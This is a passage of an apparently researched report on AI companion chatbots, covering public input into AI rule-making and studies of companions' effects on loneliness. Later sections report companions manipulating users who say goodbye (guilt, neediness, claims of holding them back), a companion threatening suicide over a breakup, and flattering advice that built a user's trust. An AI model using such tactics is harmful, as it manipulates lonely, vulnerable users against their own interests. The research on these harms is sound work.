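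To test the criteria, they asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers, to rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. The criteria scores predicted which of two replies a person preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores predicted the whole group's average ranking better, matching about three-quarters of its comparisons. This is consistent with the criteria capturing a crowd's taste reasonably well but an individual's taste poorly.

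The full version is the more useful example for companion rules, because a company that published it could not pretend everyone had agreed. But participants never saw criteria that others had written, so each of those criteria has a rating only from its author. If one person had written that a sudden change of tone makes the model unusable for them, nobody else would have had the chance to agree or disagree.

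### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had tried a different method in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to judge its own replies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organizations let members of the public write one.

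For Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. The invitation read, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on statements through an online platform called Polis and could add their own for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and suggestions that could not be implemented through a constitution.

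Huang and colleagues chose statements with support across opinion groups, rather than those with the most votes overall. Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote, and it found two. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the effective cutoff of 0.723. A statement with 95% support in one group and 30% in the other scores only 0.29. A large group therefore cannot impose its favorite principles on a smaller one that dislikes them.

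Researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's own. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and it included a principle about being flexible toward people with disabilities. The models performed about equally in language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this work to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

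That principle, which came from ordinary Americans and concerned a minority's needs, is good evidence that a broad public can notice what a company's staff overlooked. But *Collective Constitutional AI* did not ask participants what to do when principles conflict, and left such trade-offs to the model. Participants could easily have approved both "be friendly" and "do not encourage dependence", but a rule about companions has to specify which takes priority. Participants also did not discuss the statements with each other.

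### Values from the public, rules from experts

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) divided the work in a way that addresses part of this problem. They noticed that people rating a chatbot's reply to someone in crisis mix what they want to happen with a guess about which reply would bring it about. Two people who both want the user to survive may choose opposite replies because one of them is wrong about the effects.

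The researchers asked the public only for objectives. About 300 Americans discussed what AI should achieve or avoid in mental health conversations, and seven mental health experts refined their list of objectives. Another 300 or so people then voted on it. An objective passed only if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every group the researchers checked, including groups defined by age, religion, party and how often people used AI. The experts wrote rules to achieve the objectives, between 9 and 27 for each type of conversation.

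Public support for the sets of objectives ranged from 96% to 98%. As Konya and colleagues remark, agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies. Nearly everyone can support both "reduce loneliness" and "respect people's choices". People start to disagree about AI partners when a rule serves one of these objectives but undermines the other, and in this design the experts would decide between them while writing the rules. The method works well for disagreements about facts, but the public would also have to rank its objectives to resolve disagreements about which matter more.

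### Where each exercise stands on the ladder

None of these projects gave participants lasting power over a product that people use.

| Exercise | What participants could do | Who had the final word | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian data agreements | Demand information and negotiate | Employers, within agreements they had signed with unions | Partnership, though a limited one |
| UTOPIA | Design tools jointly with researchers | Union and researchers for the design; the vendor for the product | Partnership in design |
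| OpenAI's study | Rank replies and suggest criteria | OpenAI | Consultation |
| Hitzig and colleagues' dataset | Supply and rate criteria | Anyone who chooses to use the data | Consultation |
| Huang and colleagues' public constitution | Write and vote on principles | The voting formula for a research model; Anthropic for Claude | Close to partnership in the experiment, consultation for Claude |
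| Konya and colleagues' experiment | Approve objectives | Public vote on objectives, experts on rules; no company bound | Partnership in the experiment |
| OpenAI's expert council | Advise | OpenAI | Placation |

On Arnstein's ladder, the clinicians and researchers on OpenAI's council stand only one rung above the survey participants. The UN disability committee wants consultation to extend to "delegated power and citizen control", the ladder's top two rungs.

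### Sharing control over one rule

To reach partnership on "Respect real-world ties", OpenAI would need a panel that included people who use AI companions heavily and people who treat those harmed by them. Choosing the members would be hard, but the panel's powers would matter at least as much as its membership.

The panel would have to be able to change the questions it is given. If OpenAI asked only whether the model's refusals should sound kinder, it could get a helpful answer without the panel ever discussing whether an adult can switch the rule off, the issue that matters most to a forty-year-old who wants a devoted AI partner. Panel members should be able to put the rule's rank on the agenda. They might also want to discuss how much notice people get before OpenAI retires a model, which the Spec does not cover.

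They would also need evidence from the company. OpenAI knows how often the rule leads to a refusal, what users do next and how often its own clinicians disagree about such replies. It could share this in a form that protects users' privacy. The panel should have a budget for an analyst it chooses, for the same reason the metalworkers did. Members should hear from someone who lost an AI companion and from a family that blames one for a death. They should then decide how many people's comfort would justify a given risk to someone else, a question OpenAI's survey left out.

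Deciding together takes days, while ranking four replies takes a person a few minutes. But OpenAI's staff already work this way. OpenAI reports in its account of writing the Model Spec that real consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. The public might also be able to reach consensus this way.

The panel should publish its votes by group, with a minority report in the dissenters' own words. If a panel of 40 votes 31 to 9 to keep the rule at root level, OpenAI could truthfully announce 78% support. But if eight of the nine dissenters talk to a companion every night, the announcement would omit the most important fact about the vote, which is who dissented.

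Finally, the company would have to commit itself in advance. At a minimum, it could promise to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date, which would be a better kind of consultation. Partnership would require it to agree not to change the rule without the panel's consent, except where the law requires a change or someone is in danger. An emergency change could lapse after 90 days unless the panel approved it. OpenAI should also show the panel the rule's final wording and, some months later, test results on whether the model follows it.

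All this would be slow and fairly expensive. OpenAI revises the Spec several times a year, and no panel could examine every line, so the company would have to save the process for a few rules that affect people deeply. The Norwegian unions had signed agreements, but a voluntary promise from OpenAI to use this process would last only as long as its management wanted. A contract with an outside body, or a condition set by a regulator, would be harder to abandon.

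### Cover and unpaid work

Mona Sloane and three colleagues warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that companies could use participation the way some use environmental slogans, which they called "participation-washing". They also pointed out that much participation is work. People who solve an online puzzle to prove they are human may be labeling images for a machine-learning system without being paid or even knowing it.

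For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published research and interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people on fairly narrow questions. Participants seldom had a say in what the system was for or whether to build it.

Both criticisms apply to companion users. The people who protested about GPT-4o explained at length, without pay, what they valued in it. OpenAI used this feedback to make the warmth of its newer models adjustable, and then retired GPT-4o. The company saw this as listening to customers, but a protester could fairly say that they had done market research for the models that replaced GPT-4o.

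Defenders of public input reply that paying participants is easy and would answer the complaint about unpaid work, though a well-paid participant may still have no power. They add that even weak participation sometimes changes things, as it did with the disability principle in Claude's constitution. And a company that stopped consulting people because the consultation was only token would still make the decisions, but with less information.

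The best reply, in the case of OpenAI's study, is that the company published the data and some of the proposals it rejected, so outsiders can see where it departed from public opinion and ask why. A company looking only for cover would have been wiser to publish only the 80% figure. Still, the study does not show that the public chose the Spec's rules, and certainly not the companion rule, which came afterward.

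### When the majority has little at stake

Giving the general public more power could leave heavy users worse off. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Anthropic's process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That is a little unfair, since the formula required support in both opinion groups. But the formula protects a minority only if that minority is large and distinctive enough for the software to identify as a group.

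Suppose 95% of people in each of two opinion groups agree with a proposed principle that an AI should never tell a user it loves them. The principle then scores 0.90. If 2% of each group depend on an AI companion and all of them disagree, while everyone else votes as before, the score falls to 0.87. That is still far above the cutoff, so the people who would lose most have almost no effect on the result.

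Asking how strongly people feel would not necessarily protect the few who rely on a feature. On a scale like the one in CoVal, 980 people who mildly dislike affectionate chatbots might rate them −1, and 20 who rely on one might rate them 10. The average would be −0.78, so the feature would be removed.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a reason to discount some of those 980 votes. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished people's preferences about their own lives from their "external" preferences about how others should live or what others should get. He argued that counting external preferences gives some people a say in other people's lives on top of the say they have in their own. Someone who has never used a companion and finds the idea sad has an external preference. On Dworkin's view, that preference should not help decide what a widower may do with a companion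 in his own home.

Some non-users do have a personal stake, such as a woman whose husband has stopped talking to her in favor of a chatbot, or parents who worry that their children will get around an age check. The people whom the feature would harm are a second minority, and few of them will join a panel or a campaign. If the general public votes for caution, it may protect them, but more or less by accident. Relatives and clinicians could describe their situation better than a random sample could.

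The Scandinavian projects gave power over the typographers' tools to the people who would use them every day, without asking newspaper readers to vote. One drawback was that journalists also cared about page layout but belonged to a different union. People close to a technology have a strong claim to shape it, but others usually have a claim too.

The general public has a good claim to help set defaults for AI companions and protections for children, which affect nearly everyone. It has a much weaker claim to take a feature away from adults who depend on it. A majority that wants to remove such a feature should have to show evidence of serious harm and answer the objections of the people who would lose it.

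Those users should probably have more than a right to object, but an absolute veto would let contented users block protection for others hurt by the same feature. A power to delay may be the best compromise. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them. If heavy users on a panel could delay a restriction for six months, the company would have time to test a milder rule, and the users could prepare for the change if they lost.

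## Do users' reports of benefit match what studies measure?

Users who want to keep a companion feature mostly cite their own experience as evidence of benefit. "It helps me" can mean several things, and how much a user's experience proves depends on which one they mean.

### Three claims a user can make

A man who began talking to an AI companion soon after his divorce, and has done so most nights for a year, could report three kinds of benefit. He might claim relief ("I feel better after talking"), improvement ("my life is better than it was"), or net benefit ("my life is better than it would have been without this").

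He knows about relief directly. Researchers who want to find out how lonely he feels at eleven at night have to ask him.

A user who says he is doing better than a year ago is relying on memory. He can be sure of some facts, such as whether he is back at work, but people misremember old moods. Duchesne and Xu's survey of GPT-4o users had the same weakness.

The app's net benefit is the difference between his year with it and the year he would have had without it. Many people feel better a year after a divorce, however they spend their evenings. He also probably downloaded the app at a low point, and people at a low point tend to improve anyway (regression to the mean). He can say what he would have done on a particular evening without the app, but he is much less able to say whether a year of such evenings would have led him to seek company elsewhere, such as by joining a choir.

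A rule that removes a companion feature makes users live without it, so rule-makers most need to know whether the feature leaves users better off overall. This is the claim users are least able to check for themselves, because they can't observe how the same year would have gone without the feature.

### Relief after a conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, first examined some 14,400 reviews of Replika. About a fifth mentioned loneliness, and these gave the app 4.73 stars on average, compared with 3.96 for the rest. The researchers warned that this did not show the app had made anyone less lonely, since lonely people may give higher ratings.

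They then ran experiments. In one, they assigned paid online participants to different activities for 15 minutes and asked them to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | Participants | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
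| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores differ) both in people who chatted with the AI companion and in those who chatted with another participant. It fell less in people who used YouTube, and that fall could be due to chance. There was no large difference between the AI and the human stranger, but groups of about 50 are too small to establish that a companion reduces loneliness as much as a stranger does. People also felt less lonely after chatting with the AI than they had predicted. A critic who has never tried a companion and assumes it would not help may be underestimating the benefit in the same way.

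Another experiment, with 1,381 people, tested whether companion features produce the relief. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4 but had different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who talked to a caring companion and by 2.1 points among those who used a formal assistant. It did not fall among those whose bot was limited to arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Participants rated feeling heard at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. A rule that made every companion as formal as that assistant could therefore remove about three-quarters of the relief.

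The relief did not seem to build up. In a week-long experiment, 314 people talked to the chatbot Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only rated their loneliness. A session lowered the average loneliness score from 36.6 to 30.7. But the group without a chatbot scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth, so chatbot users were apparently no less lonely than that group by the time their next session began. Loneliness fell in both groups, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the daily questions themselves supportive.

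The 2024 draft of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* said in its summary that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The published version (2026) refers more cautiously to "momentary reductions".

### Trials that last for weeks

A little relief every evening could gradually improve someone's life, or it could wear off overnight. Several longer randomized trials have looked for a lasting gain, and most have not found one.

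UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive AI "friend" and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. This is consistent with the experiments on relief. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, told 404 Media that people do say they feel better when researchers ask them right after a chat.

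The trial has some weaknesses. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), points out that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. With about 100 students in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. That is larger than the relief De Freitas and colleagues measured after a single chat, so the trial could have missed a small lasting benefit.

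*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) offers little support to critics of companions. In that trial, 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Overall, the companion had no significant effect, good or bad, on their social health or relationships, though the trial was too small to rule out modest effects.

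A much larger trial tested how friendly a model should be. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of a model by altering its internal activity. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a friendship. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,500 had a single conversation.

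Four weeks of use brought "no discernible benefit to psychosocial health". The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People also felt less understood by the model over the month, whichever version they had. If feeling heard brings relief, as De Freitas and colleagues found, that relief may shrink as the months pass. Yet people with the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended.

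Only a third of the participants in this trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and the researchers told some participants to discuss government policy. The trial could therefore have missed a benefit to people who seek out AI companionship.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and MIT published two linked studies in 2025. One of them, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), reports a four-week trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

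None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, a result critics often cite. But the researchers did not randomize how much people used the chatbot, and participants who were already doing badly may have turned to it more. The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than having none, since every participant had one.

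In the other study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang and colleagues (2025) examined ordinary ChatGPT use. They used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional content and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. An average across all ChatGPT users is therefore a poor guide to heavy users, whom a rule on companionship would affect most.

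### Taking AI away

The newest trial instead removed AI from people who already used it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty services.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. A shift of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

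Critics could easily misuse this result. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of the conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people without AI had more contact with others because they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. If that is the cause, banning flirting or declarations of love would not help, because people would still ask the software for practical help they would otherwise get from others.

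The trial also probably missed the people who would lose most by giving up AI. Participants had to be willing to do so for $40 a week, and someone who regards a model as their closest friend might well refuse. About 26% of the one-day group also did not finish, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though the main result held when the researchers adjusted for this difference.

Experiences differed even among these fairly casual users. When researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 41% of the answers described an improvement, 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed results.

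### People who chose a companion

Other researchers follow people who chose on their own to use chatbots for company. These studies include users whom trials tend to miss, but they lack random assignment, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries every four months for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose use rose also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey.

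That second link appeared only when the researchers measured emotional isolation with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still turned to chatbots, but greater chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Both findings can be right, since someone can feel more alone without losing any friends. Folk told 404 Media that chatbots might be "social junk food", but he cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral because other changes in people's lives could explain it.

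Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and those heavily engaged a year later had lower well-being. This indirect link between early engagement and later well-being was very weak. Through it, a person one standard deviation more engaged at the start would be expected to score only two or three hundredths of a standard deviation lower on well-being a year later. Early engagement had no other significant link with later well-being.

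Zhang and colleagues think that companions may take time away from other people, since the more engaged users spent less time with others in person. But they asked about chatbot use and time with others in the same follow-up survey. A woman whose friends had moved away might have started talking to her companion more because she was alone. The people who returned for the follow-up had also started with lower well-being and less intense chatbot use than those who did not, although the researchers tried to correct for this.

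Results from surveys taken at a single point in time conflict even more. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Character.AI users who wanted companionship reported lower well-being, but more intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) presents this research as a reason to be cautious about relying on a companion for emotional support. But unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship in the first place.

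By contrast, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human ties. Among these users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* also cites a large Japanese study in which the positive link between companion use and well-being was strongest among the loneliest people.

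### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from when loneliness is measured. Studies that measure it within minutes of a chat find relief, while most that measure it weeks later find little or no relief. People who aren't lonely can enjoy a chat too, but lasting relief would show up only in people who were lonely to begin with, and only in the later measurements.

Whether users' reports match a study's findings also depends on which outcome the study measures. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which users' mental health improved while their offline relationships may have suffered. A user and the user's wife could therefore give opposite but accurate accounts of the same companion.

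The evidence also varies by product. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not receive it. Another review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, treats the evidence for structured therapeutic chatbots as stronger than the evidence for open-ended companions. It also notes that nobody has yet measured how much these products cause harms such as displaced human contact across a whole population.

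Differences among users are the hardest explanation to test. Retired people in Guangzhou and young Americans on Character.AI differ in age, culture, family life and the product they use, so comparing the two surveys can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

### How a survey of current users can mislead

For years, most evidence about AI companions came from people who already used them. Researchers interviewed Replika users, and in the survey of about 1,000 student users, many felt strongly supported by the app. De Freitas and colleagues consider the likely selection effects an "overwhelming problem" with this work. People who dislike an app delete it, so surveys of its users miss them.

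An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion, and their well-being is scored from 0 to 100. Over a year, the companion raises the well-being of 100 people by 20 points each, lowers that of 200 people by 10 points each, and has no effect on the other 700. The gains and losses each total 2,000 points, so the average effect is zero. Of the 900 people who do not benefit, most stop using it.

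| Effect on the person | People who started | Still using it after a year | Total effect on those still using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 20 points | 100 | 90 | +1,800 |
| No effect | 700 | 70 | 0 |
| Loses 10 points | 200 | 10 | −100 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 170 | +1,700 |

A survey of the 170 remaining users would find an average benefit of 10 points, with nine people helped for every one harmed. Yet among everyone who started, twice as many people were harmed as helped. Even if all 170 answered honestly and judged the app's effect on them correctly, the survey would still misrepresent what happens to people who download it.

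Now suppose everyone started at a low point and would have gained 5 points during the year even without the companion. Then 160 of the 170 remaining users (94%) could truthfully say their lives were better than before, but the companion helped only 90 of them (53%).

How much a survey of current users distorts the picture depends on who leaves. In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 people who returned to the study had stopped using chatbots. Heavier users were more likely to continue, but people who used the app mainly for companionship were not clearly more or less likely to. If people harmed by a companion keep using it, a survey of current users will include them, but they may not recognize the harm.

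Quitting can also protect users. If the harm stops when someone deletes the app, then after a year the companion is still hurting only 10 of the original 1,000 people and helping 90. That would be a fair argument for letting adults decide for themselves. The argument fails if the harm continues after they quit, for example because a neglected friend has stopped calling.

### How an average can hide the people who benefit

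A good trial would correct the survey, but its result could also mislead. Suppose researchers gave the companion to the same 1,000 invented people and compared them with 1,000 similar people who had none. Both groups would have the same average well-being, so the researchers would correctly report no average effect. A reader might conclude that companions make no difference to anyone, even though 100 people had gained 20 points.

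If the standard deviation of well-being were 20 points, those 100 people would have gained a full standard deviation, about four times the relief from a single chat in the De Freitas experiment. The only sign of this in the overall results would be a standard deviation of about 21.4 points instead of 20, a difference that a trial with a few hundred people would probably not detect.

Banning the companion would leave the average unchanged, but it would take 20 points from each of 100 people to spare 200 others a loss of 10 points each. Whether that is a good exchange is a question of values, and a reader who saw only the trial's average would not know the question arises.

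Researchers can find the people who benefit if they know which group to study. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 were housebound, that 80 of these were among the people helped, and that the companion had no effect on the other 20. In a trial of housebound people alone, the average gain would be 16 points. Users' own accounts are the obvious place to look for such a group. If housebound people keep describing the same benefit, researchers have good reason to study them separately.

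### What each side can claim

Users' reports of relief match the results of randomized experiments, so a critic who calls the comfort imaginary is wrong about the evidence. Users can also describe effects that researchers have hardly studied in trials. None of the trials described here lasted longer than six weeks, while some people have used the same companion for years. A loneliness questionnaire would also miss some changes, such as a woman now managing to phone her landlord.

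A user can also sometimes have decent evidence of net benefit. Suppose a man who has slept badly for twenty years sleeps well within a week of starting to use a companion, sleeps badly again during a long outage, and recovers when the service returns. Doctors sometimes test treatments on single patients in a similar way. This method works for stable problems that respond quickly, though in this case he may have slept badly because the outage upset him. It can't detect a slow loss of friends, which does not reverse when an app goes offline for a week.

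Expert critics can argue that satisfied users' reports do not show how everyone who starts using a companion fares, and that a company has little basis for advertising a general-purpose companion as a lasting cure for loneliness. The students who texted a stranger did better than those who used a chatbot, which is a reason for a university to introduce lonely students to each other before buying them a chatbot app.

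Trials have not shown that companions harm the average adult. The trial that tested social health directly found no overall effect, and the people who benefited from giving up AI had mostly used it for work. The evidence that long-term users do worse is weak, and causation could run in either direction. The trials also do not show that companions are safe for heavy users, because hardly any took part. A root-level rule based on harm to adults therefore needs better evidence than these studies provide.

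Companies could collect that evidence when they change their products. Before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it could have randomly assigned willing users to lose the model in either February or May. Researchers could have measured everyone's loneliness beforehand and followed both groups for those three months, including anyone who left ChatGPT. The people who depended on the model most might have refused to join, though the chance of keeping it for three more months would have given them a reason to accept.

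## Can a companion distort the judgment of the people who use it?

A survey of current users can mislead because unhappy users have left. Even a single user's honest answer can mislead, because the product may have helped form his judgment of it. People similarly discount, in part, a friend's praise of a new partner in the first month of a love affair.

Critics of AI companions can put the argument in four steps:

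1. Companies profit when users become attached to a companion.
2. They therefore choose designs that increase attachment.
3. Attached users approve of the companion whether or not it does them any good.
4. So a user's approval is weak evidence of benefit.

The argument depends on the words "whether or not". Suppose 90% of the people a companion helps would say it helps them, and 30% of the people it doesn't help would say the same. Someone who thinks the companion is as likely to help a user as not, and then hears that user say it helps, should be 75% confident that it does. If attachment raises the 30% to 80%, the same approval justifies only 53% confidence. The approval is then almost no evidence of benefit, but it still isn't evidence of harm.

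### Who profits from attachment

Companion apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) argues that all three reward a company for keeping users engaged. This is clearest for advertising. A subscriber who chats for five hours a night costs more to serve than one who chats for five minutes but pays the same, so a subscription company mostly needs people to renew, and attachment to a companion probably makes that more likely.

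It is harder to show that companies choose designs to create attachment. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial incentives among the possible causes of harmful behavior, and notes that the makers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion, explicitly optimized it for engagement. But the paper presents its causal links as hypotheses for others to test. It also lists training data as a possible cause, and a model trained on many love stories may produce clingy messages even if no one at the company asked for that.

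The company's motive matters less than the effect to a user deciding how far to trust their own feelings, but it matters more to a regulator, who has to decide whether to punish the company for a deliberate trick or require it to fix a fault.

### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how companions respond when someone tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand.

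In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one tactic the researchers considered manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Replies from Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, contained none, so a companion can evidently let users leave without using these tactics.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as many human hosts do when a guest leaves. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the character physically held the user back or spoke as if the user needed its permission to leave, which is harder to excuse. For three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Users write many of the characters on such platforms, so some of this behavior may not come from the company.

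In three sets of chatbot conversations that De Freitas and colleagues checked, between about 12% and 23% included a goodbye. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in the longest ones, so the people who talk most probably see chatbots' replies to goodbyes most often.

The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 paid participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye when told to. The companion replied with either a neutral message or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

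| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something to come ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint ("No, you're not going") | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
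| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed longer after every manipulative reply than after the neutral one. The relative increases are large partly because people hardly stayed at all after a neutral reply. Even the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In 250 of the conversations that continued, about 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One person offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST" just after their companion described grabbing them by the arm.

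A company therefore can't treat hours of use as proof that its customers are satisfied. But the experiments give less support to the idea that manipulation wins users' approval. People who read the needy or forceful replies were much more likely to want to quit, so their judgment worked well enough. The hint is more worrying, because people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but were no more likely to want to quit. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary of the research for a webinar, adds that people who perceive a manipulative intent are less easily kept in the conversation by curiosity. Telling users about the tactic might therefore protect them without taking anything away.

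None of this measured attachment. The participants had known their companion for at most 15 minutes, and they said goodbye when the researchers told them to, not because they had their own reason to leave, such as going to bed. A second experiment found no difference in how well the hint worked after 5 minutes of chat and after 15, but it can't show what happens after a year.

### Young adults who dated an AI

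Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Six of the relationships had ended.

Several participants described a companion that pushed the relationship forward. One woman's romance began when an AI finished an essay for her by thanking "my human partner". Another woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him and would not accept her answer. A third said her AI boyfriend would block her when they argued, and that winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

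This last woman's account comes closest to showing how a companion could distort someone's judgment. She told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do", and afterwards she trusted it more and asked for its opinion more often. A person who relies on an adviser that praises her choices will tend to think well of the adviser, even if the advice is poor. The companion also promised to find her if it ever entered the real world, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me".

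Other participants remained critical. The woman whose companion kept asking for reassurance suspected that some of his messages were the platform's way of getting her to chat. A Replika user wavered when her companion said farewell but, having finished the exam she wanted support for, decided to delete the app. The companion had earlier agreed that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people.

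The worst case involved a Character.AI companion that belittled a woman, told her what to wear and threatened suicide when she wanted to break up. She was frightened, and the relationship ended. Another user had created the companion, basing it on a character in a book who had a mental illness. The case is therefore weak evidence that anyone designed the companion to keep her subscribed, though that does not excuse the company, which still delivered the threat to her phone.

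Chen and Hiniker began their analysis with deceptive design as one of their guiding ideas, and participants chose which chats to share. A study of sixteen people can show that these things happen but not how often. Interviews with users also can't establish what a company intended, although Chen and Hiniker often write that the companions "are designed" to hold on to people. The participants' stories do make it plausible that some designs increase attachment and that attachment affects how much users approve of their companions, but nobody has yet measured how large these effects are.

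### Looking for addiction in Reddit posts

If some users are addicted, their wish to continue is poor evidence that continuing is good for them. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of addiction using 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. A language model found 8,207 descriptions of an exchange between a person and an AI companion, then labeled the role the AI played, any benefits and harms, and any of six signs of behavioral addiction.

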